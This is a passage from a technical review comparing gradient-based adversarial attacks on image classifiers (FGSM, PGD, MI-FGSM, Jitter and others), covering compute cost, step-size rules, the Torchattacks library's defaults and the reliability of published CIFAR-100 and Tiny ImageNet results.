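Each gradient computation, a forward and a backward pass, counts as one unit of compute. FGSM needs one per image. MI-FGSM and Jitter need one for each of their T steps, and PGD needs T for every random start. Taking signs, adding up old gradients and drawing noise require almost no compute by comparison.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
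| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 |
| PGD or MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 100,000 |
| Jitter, 100 steps | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random starts | 200 | 2,000,000 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because an attacker can drop an image as soon as one run has fooled the model. If the first run leaves 5,000 images correctly classified and the other nine runs fool hardly any of them, the total is about 1.1 million. If the first run fools the model on every image, the total is 200,000. Restarts therefore add much more computation on robust models than on weak ones.

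Tuning Jitter's noise level by trying five values on 100 images, at 100 steps each, adds 50,000 gradient computations, or 5% of the million that the attack itself takes. Schwinn and colleagues put the extra running time at about 1%, so they may have used shorter runs for tuning.

An attack's running time isn't proportional to the number of gradients it computes. In the NIPS 2017 competition, the winning entry computed 80 gradients per image (ten steps on eight networks) and the FGSM baseline computed one, but the winner's median time per batch was only 25 times as long. Loading the networks probably accounted for much of the baseline's 17 seconds. The gradient count is the better measure for comparing attacks on the same network because it doesn't depend on the hardware.

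The amount of computation matters most in adversarial training, where the developer repeats the attack on every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Durgule trained on 20-step PGD images for up to 75 epochs. With 60,000 training images, that is up to 90 million gradients for the attack alone. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) avoid computing attack gradients by training with random noise around the images.

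### How many steps does an attack need?

Durgule's study recorded the step at which the network first misclassified each image. This small study by one independent researcher used Fashion-MNIST images and a network with two convolutional layers. The attack was PGD with a random start and 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

With a budget of 0.1, the undefended model mostly failed at the first step. That step moves each pixel value by 6.4 levels out of 255, but the random start had already moved many of them further, so it may have caused part of the damage. Nearly all of the other 19 steps are unnecessary for a model like this. Robust accuracy after the full attack was zero, so a stronger attack could not have lowered it further.

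The two adversarially trained models, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, withstood the attack much longer. Durgule concluded from their similar loss curves that such curves are a poor guide to robustness.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two models were almost equally robust, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so you would expect similar curves. The models differed widely only at a budget of 0.2, at 8.35% and 68.24%. The step counts to failure also cover only a minority of images, since about 85% and 89% of the images that the two models first classified correctly were still classified correctly after the whole attack, even with three random starts.

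On robust models, extra steps strengthen an attack a lot at first and then very little. Going from seven to 20 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by 4.2 points. When Schwinn and colleagues went from 100 to 1,000 gradients per image with the DLR loss, the median drop across 19 models was a quarter of a point. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and losses differ, but a comparison between a 10-step attack and a 100-step attack is more suspect than one between 100 steps and 1,000.

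### Step-size rules

Three rules for the step size α are common. The table gives the step in levels out of 255, for a budget of eight levels:

| Rule | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Total movement, Tα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | ε |
| 2.5ε/T | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5ε |
| Fixed 2/255 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5ε, 5ε and 25ε |

At ten steps and a budget of 8/255, the second and third rules both give the ε/4 that Durgule used. At 100 steps, the two rules differ by a factor of ten.

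The last column matters because a pixel value that starts at the clean image can't move further than Tα. If Tα is less than ε, the attack can't reach the edge of the budget, whatever the gradients are. For example, if someone plots success against the budget using ten steps of 2/255 throughout, the curve will level off beyond 20/255, even if the model would fail at larger perturbations.

A random start makes the requirement stricter, since a pixel value can begin at the wrong edge and have 2ε to travel. Take a value that starts at a random point between −ε and ε and then moves in the same direction at every step, for a total distance R of at most 2ε. It reaches the edge with probability R/2ε, and its average final change in that direction is

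$$\varepsilon - \frac{(2\varepsilon - R)^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

With steps of ε/T, R equals ε. Only half of the randomly started values reach the edge and the average change is 0.75ε, so on a perfectly linear loss the attack would achieve only three quarters of the possible increase. The same steps would achieve all of it if they started from the clean image. The ε/T rule therefore suits MI-FGSM, which starts there, but weakens PGD with a random start. With steps of 2.5ε/T, even a value that starts at the opposite edge gets across, and in a ten-step attack it needs only eight steps to do so.

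Steps can also be too large. Wu and colleagues lowered the budget to 2/255 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If an attack kept a fixed step of 2/255 at that budget, one step would cover the whole distance from the clean image to the edge of the allowed range. An attack that starts at the clean image could then only leave each pixel value unchanged or move it by the full budget in either direction, apart from clipping at black and white. It would still recompute its gradients, but it couldn't take the small steps that make I-FGSM better than FGSM.

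### What a software library runs by default

Torchattacks (Kim, 2020) is a PyTorch library that includes all four attacks. Its current documentation gives each a default perturbation budget of 8/255, and the three iterative attacks take ten steps of 2/255 by default.

| Attack | In the original experiments | Library default |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step of ε | One step of ε |
| PGD | Up to 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, 7 or 20 steps on CIFAR-10 | 10 steps, one random start |
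| MI-FGSM | 10 steps of ε/10, gradient divided by its L1 norm | 10 steps of 2/255, gradient divided by its mean absolute value |
| Jitter | 100 APGD steps, σ tuned for each model, Euclidean norm in the divisor, earlier success kept | 10 PGD steps, σ = 0.1, L∞ norm in the divisor, last image returned |

With these defaults, PGD, MI-FGSM and Jitter use the same step size and the same amount of computation, so results from the library's versions are fairly comparable with one another, but much less so with the results in the papers.

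For PGD, the main difference is the amount of computation allowed. The Torchattacks PGD code runs once from a random start and has no restart setting. Kim describes a separate tool, MultiAttack, which combines several attacks. Users can get restarts by giving it several copies of PGD.

One of the two differences for MI-FGSM is harmless. Torchattacks divides the gradient by its mean absolute value, which only makes every normalised gradient larger by the same constant (3,072 for a CIFAR image), so the signs of the running total stay the same.

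At a budget of 8/255, the library's MI-FGSM will tend to make larger perturbations than the published one because its steps are larger. Dong and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10 in their experiments, so a pixel value that changes direction even once cannot end at the edge of the budget. With the library's ten steps of 2/255, a value can take three steps in the wrong direction and seven in the right one and still end there. The difference nearly disappears at 16/255, the budget in those experiments, because the published step is then 1.6/255, close to the library's 2/255.

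Copying an example is riskier than using the defaults. Kim's 2020 report runs PGD in one place with two steps of 4/255 and no random start, which is a two-step I-FGSM, and in another with seven steps of 2/255. Its MI-FGSM example takes five steps. The PGD example in the current documentation uses ten steps of 1/255, half the default size. By the formula above, only 62.5% of pixel values that move consistently in one direction would then reach the edge, and their average change would be 0.86ε. A paper that says only that it used "PGD from Torchattacks" could have used any of these settings.

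Other attacks in Torchattacks have the same problem. For I-FGSM, which it calls BIM, the library can set the number of steps by Kurakin and colleagues' rule, but it keeps its own default step size of two levels instead of their one level. VMI-FGSM samples five nearby points by default instead of 20, so a ten-step run computes 60 gradients instead of 210. APGD defaults to ten steps, so its exploration phase lasts about two steps, compared with 22 in a 100-step run.

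### The library's version of Jitter

The Jitter code in Torchattacks differs most from its paper. It keeps the rescaling with s = 10 and adds new noise at every step, but it replaces the Euclidean distance L with the squared error L²/C, where C is the number of classes.

Until the image is misclassified, the two losses would give the same signed step for the same noise. The gradient of L² is 2L times the gradient of L, and 2L/C is positive, so every sign stays the same.

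After misclassification, both versions divide by the size of the perturbation δ. Leaving out positive common factors, which don't affect signs, the directions they follow are

$$\text{paper: } \frac{\nabla L}{L} - \frac{\nabla \|\delta\|}{\|\delta\|} \qquad\qquad \text{library: } \frac{2\,\nabla L}{L} - \frac{\nabla \|\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The second term pulls the perturbation back towards zero. Squaring the error doubles the first term, which halves the second term's relative weight.

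The choice of norm further weakens the pull toward smaller perturbations for most pixels. Schwinn and colleagues used the Euclidean norm in their experiments, which pulls every changed pixel value back in proportion to its change. The L∞ norm, the library's default, depends only on the largest change, so it pulls back only the value or values tied for the largest. If several are tied, reducing just one of them doesn't lower the norm. Schwinn and colleagues do allow the L∞ norm as an option, but the library's default is unlikely to reproduce the small perturbations they reported.

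A more serious difference is that the library's code returns the image from the last step, even if only an earlier image fooled the model. For example, the image might cross the decision boundary at step 6, and the final step, a quarter of the budget long, might carry it back. The published attack would keep the image from step 6, but the library returns the correctly classified one and the attack counts as a failure. This is probably uncommon, because most steps after a success still push away from the true class, but it can only lower the success rate. The library's PGD and MI-FGSM also return their last image, so they can lose a success too.

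The remedy would add almost no computation. The Jitter code already computes the predicted label at every step to determine whether to divide, so it would only have to save the image whenever that label is wrong. One more forward pass would check the last image.

The effect of fixing σ at 0.1 is unknown, because Schwinn and colleagues tuned σ for each model and published no results for one value across all models. Going from 100 adaptive steps to ten fixed ones probably lowers Jitter's success rate, though a cut like that also lowers the success rates of I-FGSM and PGD somewhat.

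### Does the same noise mean the same thing on more classes?

Jitter adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the C outputs. The expected squared length of the noise vector is Cσ², so its typical length is about σ√C. At σ = 0.1, this is 0.32 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.41 on Tiny ImageNet. The last figure equals √2, the greatest possible distance between the probabilities and the true label.

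This is a derivation, not a measured effect, and it doesn't follow that the attack's steps become noisier. The weight of a wrong class in the gradient depends on the noise on that class and on a probability-weighted average of all the noise, so noise on very unlikely classes hardly counts. To see what happens, suppose the true class has the highest logit and every other class has half that value. With s = 10, the bracket in the gradient formula for Jitter then comes out as follows for a wrong class:

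| Classes | Length of the noise vector | Rescaled probability of the true class | Bracket without noise | Typical noise in the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 43% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In this example the noise dominates the step with ten classes but not with 100 or 200, because the scale factor is fixed. When more wrong classes share the probability, the rescaled classifier is less confident and its noise-free gradient is stronger. Real logits are less regular, but the example shows that s and σ should be tuned together when the number of classes changes, and that there is no clear justification for shrinking σ just to keep the noise vector the same length.

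After misclassification, however, the longer noise vector weakens the push away from the true class. This push is the first term in the direction above, ∇L/L, which is proportional to 1/L², and the noise adds Cσ² to the average value of L². If the squared distance without noise is 1, L² averages 1.1 with ten classes, 2 with 100 and 3 with 200. Relative to the pull that shrinks the perturbation, the push is then roughly half as strong on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and about a third as strong on Tiny ImageNet. An implementation that doesn't save earlier successes can therefore lose more of them on datasets with many classes.

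### A five-step variant

*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* uses yet another Jitter. Besides taking only five steps, it follows the gradient itself instead of its signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L^2}{\|\nabla_x L^2\|_\infty}$$

Only the pixel value with the largest gradient moves by the full ε. A value whose gradient is a twentieth of the largest moves by ε/20, and if that ratio persists, it moves by a total of ε/4 in five steps. A signed step would move it by the full ε at once. The L∞ budget allows every value to change by ε, so this update leaves most of the budget unused.

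The results suggest that the attack was weak. An ordinarily trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, classified 89.82% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 78.60% under this attack with a budget of 0.035. On the usual 0 to 1 scale, 0.035 is about nine levels, and a ten-step PGD attack of that size would normally reduce an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero. Another possible reason for the weakness is that the budget applies to normalised images. Normalisation divides CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation of about 0.25, so a change of 0.035 afterwards corresponds to only about two levels. Kim warns users about this and tells them to keep the images between 0 and 1 and put the normalisation inside the model.

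### What to hold equal

A fair comparison uses the same model, images, perturbation budget and pixel scale for every attack. The output format should also match, because Kim's library can convert the attacked images to whole-number pixel values, which hurts small perturbations most. On a CIFAR image, Jitter's published average perturbation length of 0.19 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.9 levels per pixel value, compared with 2.4 for cross-entropy, so rounding could undo more of Jitter's successes.

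Each attack should also get the same number of gradients per image, including those used for restarts and tuning. If Jitter is tried at five noise levels, PGD should get as many gradients for trying different step sizes. The rule on whether to keep an earlier success should be the same for every attack. Randomised attacks also need several runs with different seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky start.

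The remaining settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. In a test of momentum, PGD and MI-FGSM should share the same starting point, step size and loss, because otherwise an advantage from being able to move farther can be mistaken for a benefit of momentum. A test of Jitter's loss should use the same update rule for each loss. The library's UPGD is convenient for both tests because it offers three losses and optional momentum, although a user would have to add Jitter's loss. By default, UPGD starts at the clean image and uses a decay factor of 1, which makes it closer to MI-FGSM than to PGD, despite its name.

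FGSM uses only one gradient per image, so no choice of settings can make it match the computation of the iterative attacks. Plotting success rate against gradients per image still allows a comparison, with FGSM as a single point at 1 and each iterative attack as a curve. If an attack's step size depends on the total number of steps, T, each point on its curve needs a separate run, because the first ten steps of a 100-step MI-FGSM attack cover only a tenth of the perturbation budget.

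## Which attack succeeds most often on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet?

FGSM has the lowest success rate in nearly every white-box comparison on these two datasets. The ranking of the other attacks depends on the model. Against undefended models, the success rates of PGD, Jitter and a variant of MI-FGSM are usually within a percentage point of one another at a small perturbation budget, and at 8/255 all three succeed on almost every image. Against adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, attacks that use a better loss function than cross-entropy have success rates a few percentage points higher than PGD's.

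### Undefended models at 2/255

The newest results that include both datasets and Jitter come from research on dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small set of synthetic images that can still train a network to classify real photographs. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tested attacks on networks trained this way, using the DD-RobustBench protocol from Wu and colleagues. With 50 synthetic images per class, the training set is a tenth of its original size on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The resulting networks are weak classifiers, so their clean accuracy has to be reported alongside every other figure.

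The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly at a budget of 2/255. In every row except the last, the training data are 50 synthetic images per class, labelled by the distillation method that produced them. Most of the networks are small convolutional networks with three or four blocks, but the SRe²L networks are ResNet-18s. Both studies report VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuned version of MI-FGSM, instead of the plain attack.

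| Dataset | Training data | Clean | FGSM | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ROME | 46.41% | 10.43% | 7.23% | 6.84% | 7.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | SRe²L | 53.95% | 15.08% | 8.04% | 5.49% | 8.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | D⁴M | 51.10% | 5.17% | 3.14% | 2.92% | 3.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | IDM | 46.13% | 7.88% | 5.11% | 4.91% | 5.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | DREAM | 46.84% | 6.78% | 4.46% | 4.33% | 4.95% |
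| Tiny ImageNet | ROME | 25.82% | 2.52% | 1.83% | 1.23% | 1.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SRe²L | 43.24% | 5.71% | 2.70% | 2.60% | 2.72% |
| Tiny ImageNet | D⁴M | 42.89% | 6.30% | 3.14% | 2.85% | 3.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | IDM | 26.89% | 2.74% | 1.69% | 1.71% | 1.63% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DREAM | 17.46% | 1.65% | 1.14% | 1.10% | 0.80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All real training images | 38.77% | 4.92% | 3.20% | 3.00% | 2.62% |

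The ROME rows are from *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), and the rest are from Wu and colleagues. The 2026 paper also includes SRe²L and D⁴M rows, but their figures are identical to Wu and colleagues', so they don't count as a second measurement.

VMI-FGSM has a small but consistent lead on CIFAR-100, beating PGD in all five rows, by 0.13 to 0.39 points in four of them and by 2.55 points on SRe²L. With 10,000 test images, a lead of 0.2 points is 20 images. VMI-FGSM also needs much more computation than PGD, because it computes several gradients per step instead of one. On Tiny ImageNet, VMI-FGSM and Jitter each come first in three of the six rows.

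In the table, the choice of iterative attack makes much difference only for the SRe²L network on CIFAR-100, where none of the listed attacks does very well. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four stronger attacks, cut that network's accuracy to 2.06%, while PGD cut it to 8.04%. On the D⁴M network, AutoAttack cut accuracy to 2.56% and PGD to 3.14%.

Wu and colleagues also report a drop rate, the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. If no wrong answer becomes right, this equals the success rate on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On the D⁴M network for CIFAR-100, the drop rate is 90% for FGSM, 93% for Jitter and 94% for both PGD and VMI-FGSM. On the network trained on all of Tiny ImageNet, it is 87% for FGSM, 92% for both PGD and VMI-FGSM, and 93% for Jitter.

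The network trained on all the real CIFAR-100 images was even easier to fool. It classified 55.74% of the clean images correctly, but only 3.07% under FGSM, 1.80% under Jitter and 0.86% under VMI-FGSM. FGSM, the weakest of these attacks, already had a drop rate of 94%, so a stronger attack could score less than six points higher.

The ranking of the iterative attacks also shifts with the amount of training data. Four of the distillation methods (SRe²L, D⁴M, IDM and DREAM) each produced training sets with 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 images per class, giving 20 networks per dataset. Of FGSM, PGD, VMI-FGSM and Jitter, VMI-FGSM was the strongest on all 12 CIFAR-100 networks trained on ten or more images per class, and on none of the other eight. On Tiny ImageNet, Jitter was the strongest on 11 networks and VMI-FGSM on six. FGSM was never the strongest. Across both datasets, Jitter did best on the weakest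 networks, coming first on seven of the eight trained on one image per class but only two of the eight trained on 50.

### How far to trust these figures

Wu and colleagues ran the iterative attacks for ten iterations and fixed the step size at 2/255 for every budget. At a budget of 2/255, each step was therefore as large as FGSM's single step, which probably explains why five iterations gave much the same results as ten.

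PGD left the CIFAR-100 networks with accuracy two to seven points lower than FGSM did, even though each PGD step was as large as the whole perturbation budget. Recomputing the gradient therefore helps even with steps that large. Smaller steps might have widened the gap between PGD and FGSM, or changed the order of the iterative attacks, which differ from one another by much less.

The 2026 study has a more serious problem. Its table covers 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 images per class and presents every figure as the average of five runs, but all 36 ROME entries for 5 and 30 images at 2/255 match linear interpolation between the neighbouring entries, to within rounding. Under Jitter, for example, CIFAR-100 accuracy is 9.67% with 10 images per class and 7.07% with 50, and the entry for 30 is 8.37%, exactly halfway. The clean accuracies follow the same pattern, as do most entries for C²R, the study's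 own method.

Measured accuracies wouldn't line up like this, so someone probably filled in the columns for 5 and 30 images per class by interpolation. The paper's main text lists only 1, 10 and 50 images per class, which supports this explanation. The entries for 50 images may still be sound, but the columns for 5 and 30 add no evidence about which attack is stronger.

The remaining columns also contain odd results, in which FGSM beat an iterative attack. On the ROME network for CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, VMI-FGSM left 10.10% accuracy and FGSM left 9.48%. On the C²R network for CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, PGD left 29.12% and FGSM left 28.24%. An iterative attack can do worse than a single step on an unusual loss surface, as it does on the two-pixel loss when its step is too large. The attacks may also have had different settings, or the table may contain mistakes. Wu and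 colleagues' figures look more regular and deserve more weight.

### What happens at 8/255

Raising the budget to the usual 8/255 removes most of the information. These are the accuracies of the D⁴M networks with 50 images per class, as *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* reports them:

| Dataset | Budget | FGSM | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 5.17% | 3.14% | 2.92% | 3.80% |
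| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.87% | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2/255 | 6.30% | 3.14% | 2.85% | 3.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.83% | 0.30% | 0.34% | 0.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.59% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 27.13% | 23.08% | 23.22% | 24.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 8.50% | 3.84% | 4.25% | 9.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.86% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 5.96% |

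The study's table for 8/255 has 150 accuracy entries for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (three distillation methods, five set sizes, five attacks and two datasets), and none is above 1.40%. An accuracy of 0.02% means that two images out of 10,000 are still classified correctly. That is hardly evidence that an attack is weaker than one that leaves none, and a stronger attack could barely lower the accuracy further.

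When attacks leave accuracy near zero, a floor effect hides real differences between them, and their order can be due to chance. For example, on the ROME network for CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, FGSM left 0.35% accuracy and PGD left 0.67%. A ranking by success rate would therefore put FGSM ahead of PGD, but this isn't good evidence that FGSM's one step works better than PGD's ten.

Success at 8/255 is therefore a poor reason to choose one iterative attack over another on undefended models for these datasets. Computation time, perturbation size and transfer rate are more likely to differ enough to guide the choice. Comparing white-box strength requires either a smaller perturbation budget, at which some images are still classified correctly, or a more robust model.

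### Why does Jitter do worse than FGSM on CIFAR-10?

A floor effect can't explain Jitter's weaker results on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, PGD fooled the D⁴M network on nearly every image, but Jitter left almost 6% correctly classified, seven times as many as FGSM. The same happened with all three distillation methods at all five set sizes. On the ROME networks, Jitter left between 6.42% and 8.90% correct.

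On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the order is reversed. Jitter reduced accuracy more than FGSM did in 28 of the 30 comparisons at 8/255, tied in one, and was behind by one image in 10,000 in the other.

Resolution doesn't explain the difference. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* also tests six subsets of ImageNet, each with ten classes and images of 128×128 pixels. Networks kept more accuracy under Jitter than under FGSM in all 36 comparisons at 8/255. On ImageNette, one of the subsets, a network trained on ten synthetic images per class kept 0.80% accuracy under FGSM and 11.40% under Jitter. Jitter is therefore weaker than FGSM at both the lowest and the highest resolution in the study, but only on datasets with ten classes.

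The step size alone is also unlikely to be the cause. If the studies gave every iterative attack the same ten steps, as the protocol requires, PGD reached almost zero using the same steps with which Jitter stopped improving.

A better candidate is Jitter's noise. Before the classifier makes a mistake, the attack has to raise the logit of some wrong class relative to the true one. Suppose that one wrong class holds nearly all the probability that the true class doesn't, and let q be its rescaled probability. The bracket in the gradient formula for Jitter, which decides whether the attack raises or lowers this class, then simplifies to roughly

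$$2q + n_w - n_y$$

where n_w and n_y are the noise on the wrong class and on the true class. With σ = 0.1, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 0.14. When q is 10%, noise reverses the direction in about 8% of steps. At 5% it does so in 24% of them, and at 0.7%, which corresponds to a runner-up with half the top logit, in 46%.

If an image stayed in that last condition for the whole run, ten steps would take it forward 5.4 times and back 4.6 times on average, a net gain of less than one step. The typical spread is about three steps, so chance would matter far more than the gradient. Some images would drift towards another class, making the classifier less sure, and the gradient would then matter more than chance. Others would drift the wrong way and become harder to move. A larger budget does little for those images, because their steps don't use up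 the existing one.

This matches how accuracy under Jitter levels off. On the D⁴M network, doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 cut accuracy from 3.84% to 0.06% under PGD, but only from 9.60% to 5.96% under Jitter.

This explanation also matches the split by number of classes. In the earlier example, where every wrong class has half the top logit, noise reverses the direction for a given wrong class in about a third of steps with ten classes, but in only about 2% with 100 classes and 1% with 200. The explanation also fits Jitter's success on networks trained on one image per class, which are probably unsure of most images.

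Another possible explanation is that the code loses some of Jitter's successes, but this doesn't fit the pattern well. Both studies use Torchattacks' name for the variance-tuned attack, VMIFGSM, so they may well have used that library, whose Jitter returns the last image even if only an earlier one fooled the model. However, once the image is misclassified, q is usually above one half, which makes the first term larger than 1, and noise of 0.14 almost never reverses that. The pull towards smaller perturbations should also be relatively stronger with more classes, so lost successes ought to be more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

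This explanation is inferred from the formula and the pattern of results. Running the same attack on the same networks with σ = 0 would test it directly. If the noise is the cause, the networks' accuracy under Jitter on CIFAR-10 should fall close to their accuracy under PGD. More steps should help too, which would explain why Schwinn and colleagues didn't have this problem on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and a noise level tuned for each model. Until someone runs this test, the CIFAR-10 rows are better evidence against ten-step Jitter with untuned noise than against Jitter's loss function.

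### Adversarially trained models and the choice of loss

Attacks can differ in success rate on adversarially trained models, which also expose a weakness of cross-entropy: the loss can be higher for an image the classifier gets right than for one it gets wrong. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. For the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. For the second, it gives the true class 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057.

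PGD selects the version of the image that fails to change the label, because it maximizes cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the true class. Spreading the remaining probability over many wrong classes raises the loss as much as concentrating it on one, but only concentrating it changes the label. Liu and colleagues call an image with high loss but an unchanged label a "high-loss non-adversarial example".

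With more classes, the loss can be a less reliable guide to whether an attack has succeeded. If the classifier gives the true class a probability above one half, its prediction is correct and the loss is below 0.69. If that probability is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, some other class has a higher probability, so the prediction is wrong. The loss is then above log C, which is 2.30 for CIFAR-10, 4.61 for CIFAR-100 and 5.30 for Tiny ImageNet. When the loss is between 0.69 and log C, the prediction could be right or wrong, and this range is more than twice as wide for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10.

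SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization), the attack that Liu and colleagues propose, goes through several losses in turn. In its first stage it lowers the true class's probability, p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, which is positive, so each signed step is the same as in PGD with cross-entropy. The novelty is in what comes next. As long as the image is still classified correctly, the loss in stage n is

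$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

where p_τ is the highest probability of any wrong class, p_(n) is the n-th highest probability overall, and ζ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the second stage, the second-highest probability is p_τ itself, so the denominator is constant. The signed steps are then those of the probability margin that Xie and colleagues had proposed in 2024. In the third stage, the denominator is the gap between the runner-up and the third class, much as in the DLR loss but with probabilities in place of logits. Raising the loss now also lifts the runner-up away from the third class, which is the concentration that cross-entropy doesn't reward.

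SDM is largely PGD with a sequence of losses. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), an earlier paper on the attack, compared it with PGD, CW and two versions of APGD on defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 under the L∞ norm. The error rate under SDM was 3.49 points higher than under PGD, 3.77 higher than under CW, and 2.80 and 1.57 higher than under the two APGD versions. These figures combine both datasets and include attacks with a Euclidean budget, so they are not specific to CIFAR-100.

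The lead over PGD is still informative because both attacks used 1,000 gradients per image. PGD remained about three and a half points behind, so more steps alone don't make up for its loss function. A random start or a better step size might have closed part of the gap.

On robust CIFAR-100 models, Jitter's loss and the probability margin improve on cross-entropy by similar amounts. The three studies used different models, so their figures can't be used to rank Jitter, the probability margin and SDM against one another. But the results of all three indicate that cross-entropy is the weak part of PGD on these models, and that replacing it typically gains a few points. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, which gives some reason to expect a similar lead for Jitter there, though this is an extrapolation.

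### A combined attack with a 99.9% success rate

*DASH* (2025) reports a much higher success rate on robust CIFAR-100 models, using what it calls a meta-attack. DASH runs several existing attacks on an image, averages their outputs with learned weights, and passes the result to the next stage, which repeats the process. It learns the weights by balancing misclassification against visible distortion. Using PGD, MI-FGSM and CW, DASH fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, published by Cui and colleagues in 2024, on 99.90% of images.

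This percentage is the success rate of the combination, not of PGD or MI-FGSM alone. The supplement to *DASH* reports success rates from 97.75% to 100% for five combinations on this model, all of which include CW. The combinations differ from one another in several attacks at once, so comparing them doesn't show what MI-FGSM contributes.

The supplement also gives success rates for some attacks on their own. It states a budget of 7/255 for the L∞ attacks, and these are the white-box figures for four robust CIFAR-100 models:

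| Model under attack | PI-FGSM++ | CW | AutoAttack | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | 62.20% | 84.14% | 76.77% | 99.77% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 63.55% | 83.57% | 78.34% | 99.67% |
| Addepalli and colleagues, 2022 | 68.47% | 84.18% | 77.90% | 99.22% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | 68.03% | 79.90% | 76.25% | 99.57% |

PI-FGSM++ is a later relative of I-FGSM that spreads each step over patches of pixels. It is the attack in the table most similar to the four compared here, and its success rate was 8 to 15 points lower than AutoAttack's.

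DASH's lead over AutoAttack is suspiciously large. If several images are all within 7/255 of the clean one, any weighted average of them is too, because each of its pixel values lies between the lowest and highest of the originals. So if DASH kept to the budget, it must have found adversarial examples within it for nearly all of the images on which AutoAttack failed, more than a fifth of the total. That is possible in principle, but very surprising on models of this kind.

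A more likely explanation is that the perturbations are larger than 7/255. The CW attack in this study has no hard limit and only penalises the Euclidean size of the change, which would also explain how it beats AutoAttack. Each stage of DASH also starts from the output of the previous one, and the supplement describes PGD's limit as measured from the adversarial image, not the clean one. If the code does the same, each stage can add as much as another 7/255. CW's learned weight fell during training, so this accumulation may matter more than CW does.

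In these experiments, PGD used ten steps of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) each, and the FGSM variants used a decay factor of 1. These settings are reasonable for comparing PGD with MI-FGSM at 7/255, but the supplement does not report a separate success rate for either attack.

### Where plain MI-FGSM fits

The result tables in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* report VMI-FGSM rather than plain MI-FGSM, although the appendix describes MI-FGSM alongside FGSM, PGD and Jitter. Treating the VMI-FGSM results as MI-FGSM results could credit momentum with gains that come from sampling nearby gradients.

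The column still gives a rough idea of what to expect from MI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM uses MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient and adds several more gradients per step, yet at 2/255 it beat PGD by less than 0.4 points in eight of the 11 rows and did slightly worse in another. Momentum alone seems unlikely to do much better. Dong and colleagues' white-box results don't show whether it would, because I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both succeeded on nearly every image.

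Momentum could even lower the success rate at the step size used in these experiments. When one step covers the whole budget, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reach FGSM's image after their first step. I-FGSM then moves every pixel value whose gradient has changed sign. MI-FGSM moves only those where the new gradient is large enough to reverse the sign of the accumulated gradient, so it stays closer to FGSM's image, at least at first. Its success rate may therefore fall between those of FGSM and PGD.

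On an adversarially trained model with smaller steps, plain MI-FGSM should succeed about as often as PGD, because both raise cross-entropy and both can select a high-loss image that the model still classifies correctly. Croce and Hein's results offer some indirect support. PGD with momentum was still weaker than APGD on most of their models, though their momentum acted on positions instead of gradients. This suggests that an attacker who wants a few more points of white-box success on CIFAR-100 should change the loss before adding momentum.

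## Which attack's images fool other models most often?

On a large CIFAR-10 benchmark, PGD's images fool other models more often than MI-FGSM's. This may be surprising, because momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate in the original ImageNet experiments. Against adversarially trained targets, the attacks barely differ. None of the transfer studies discussed below includes Jitter.

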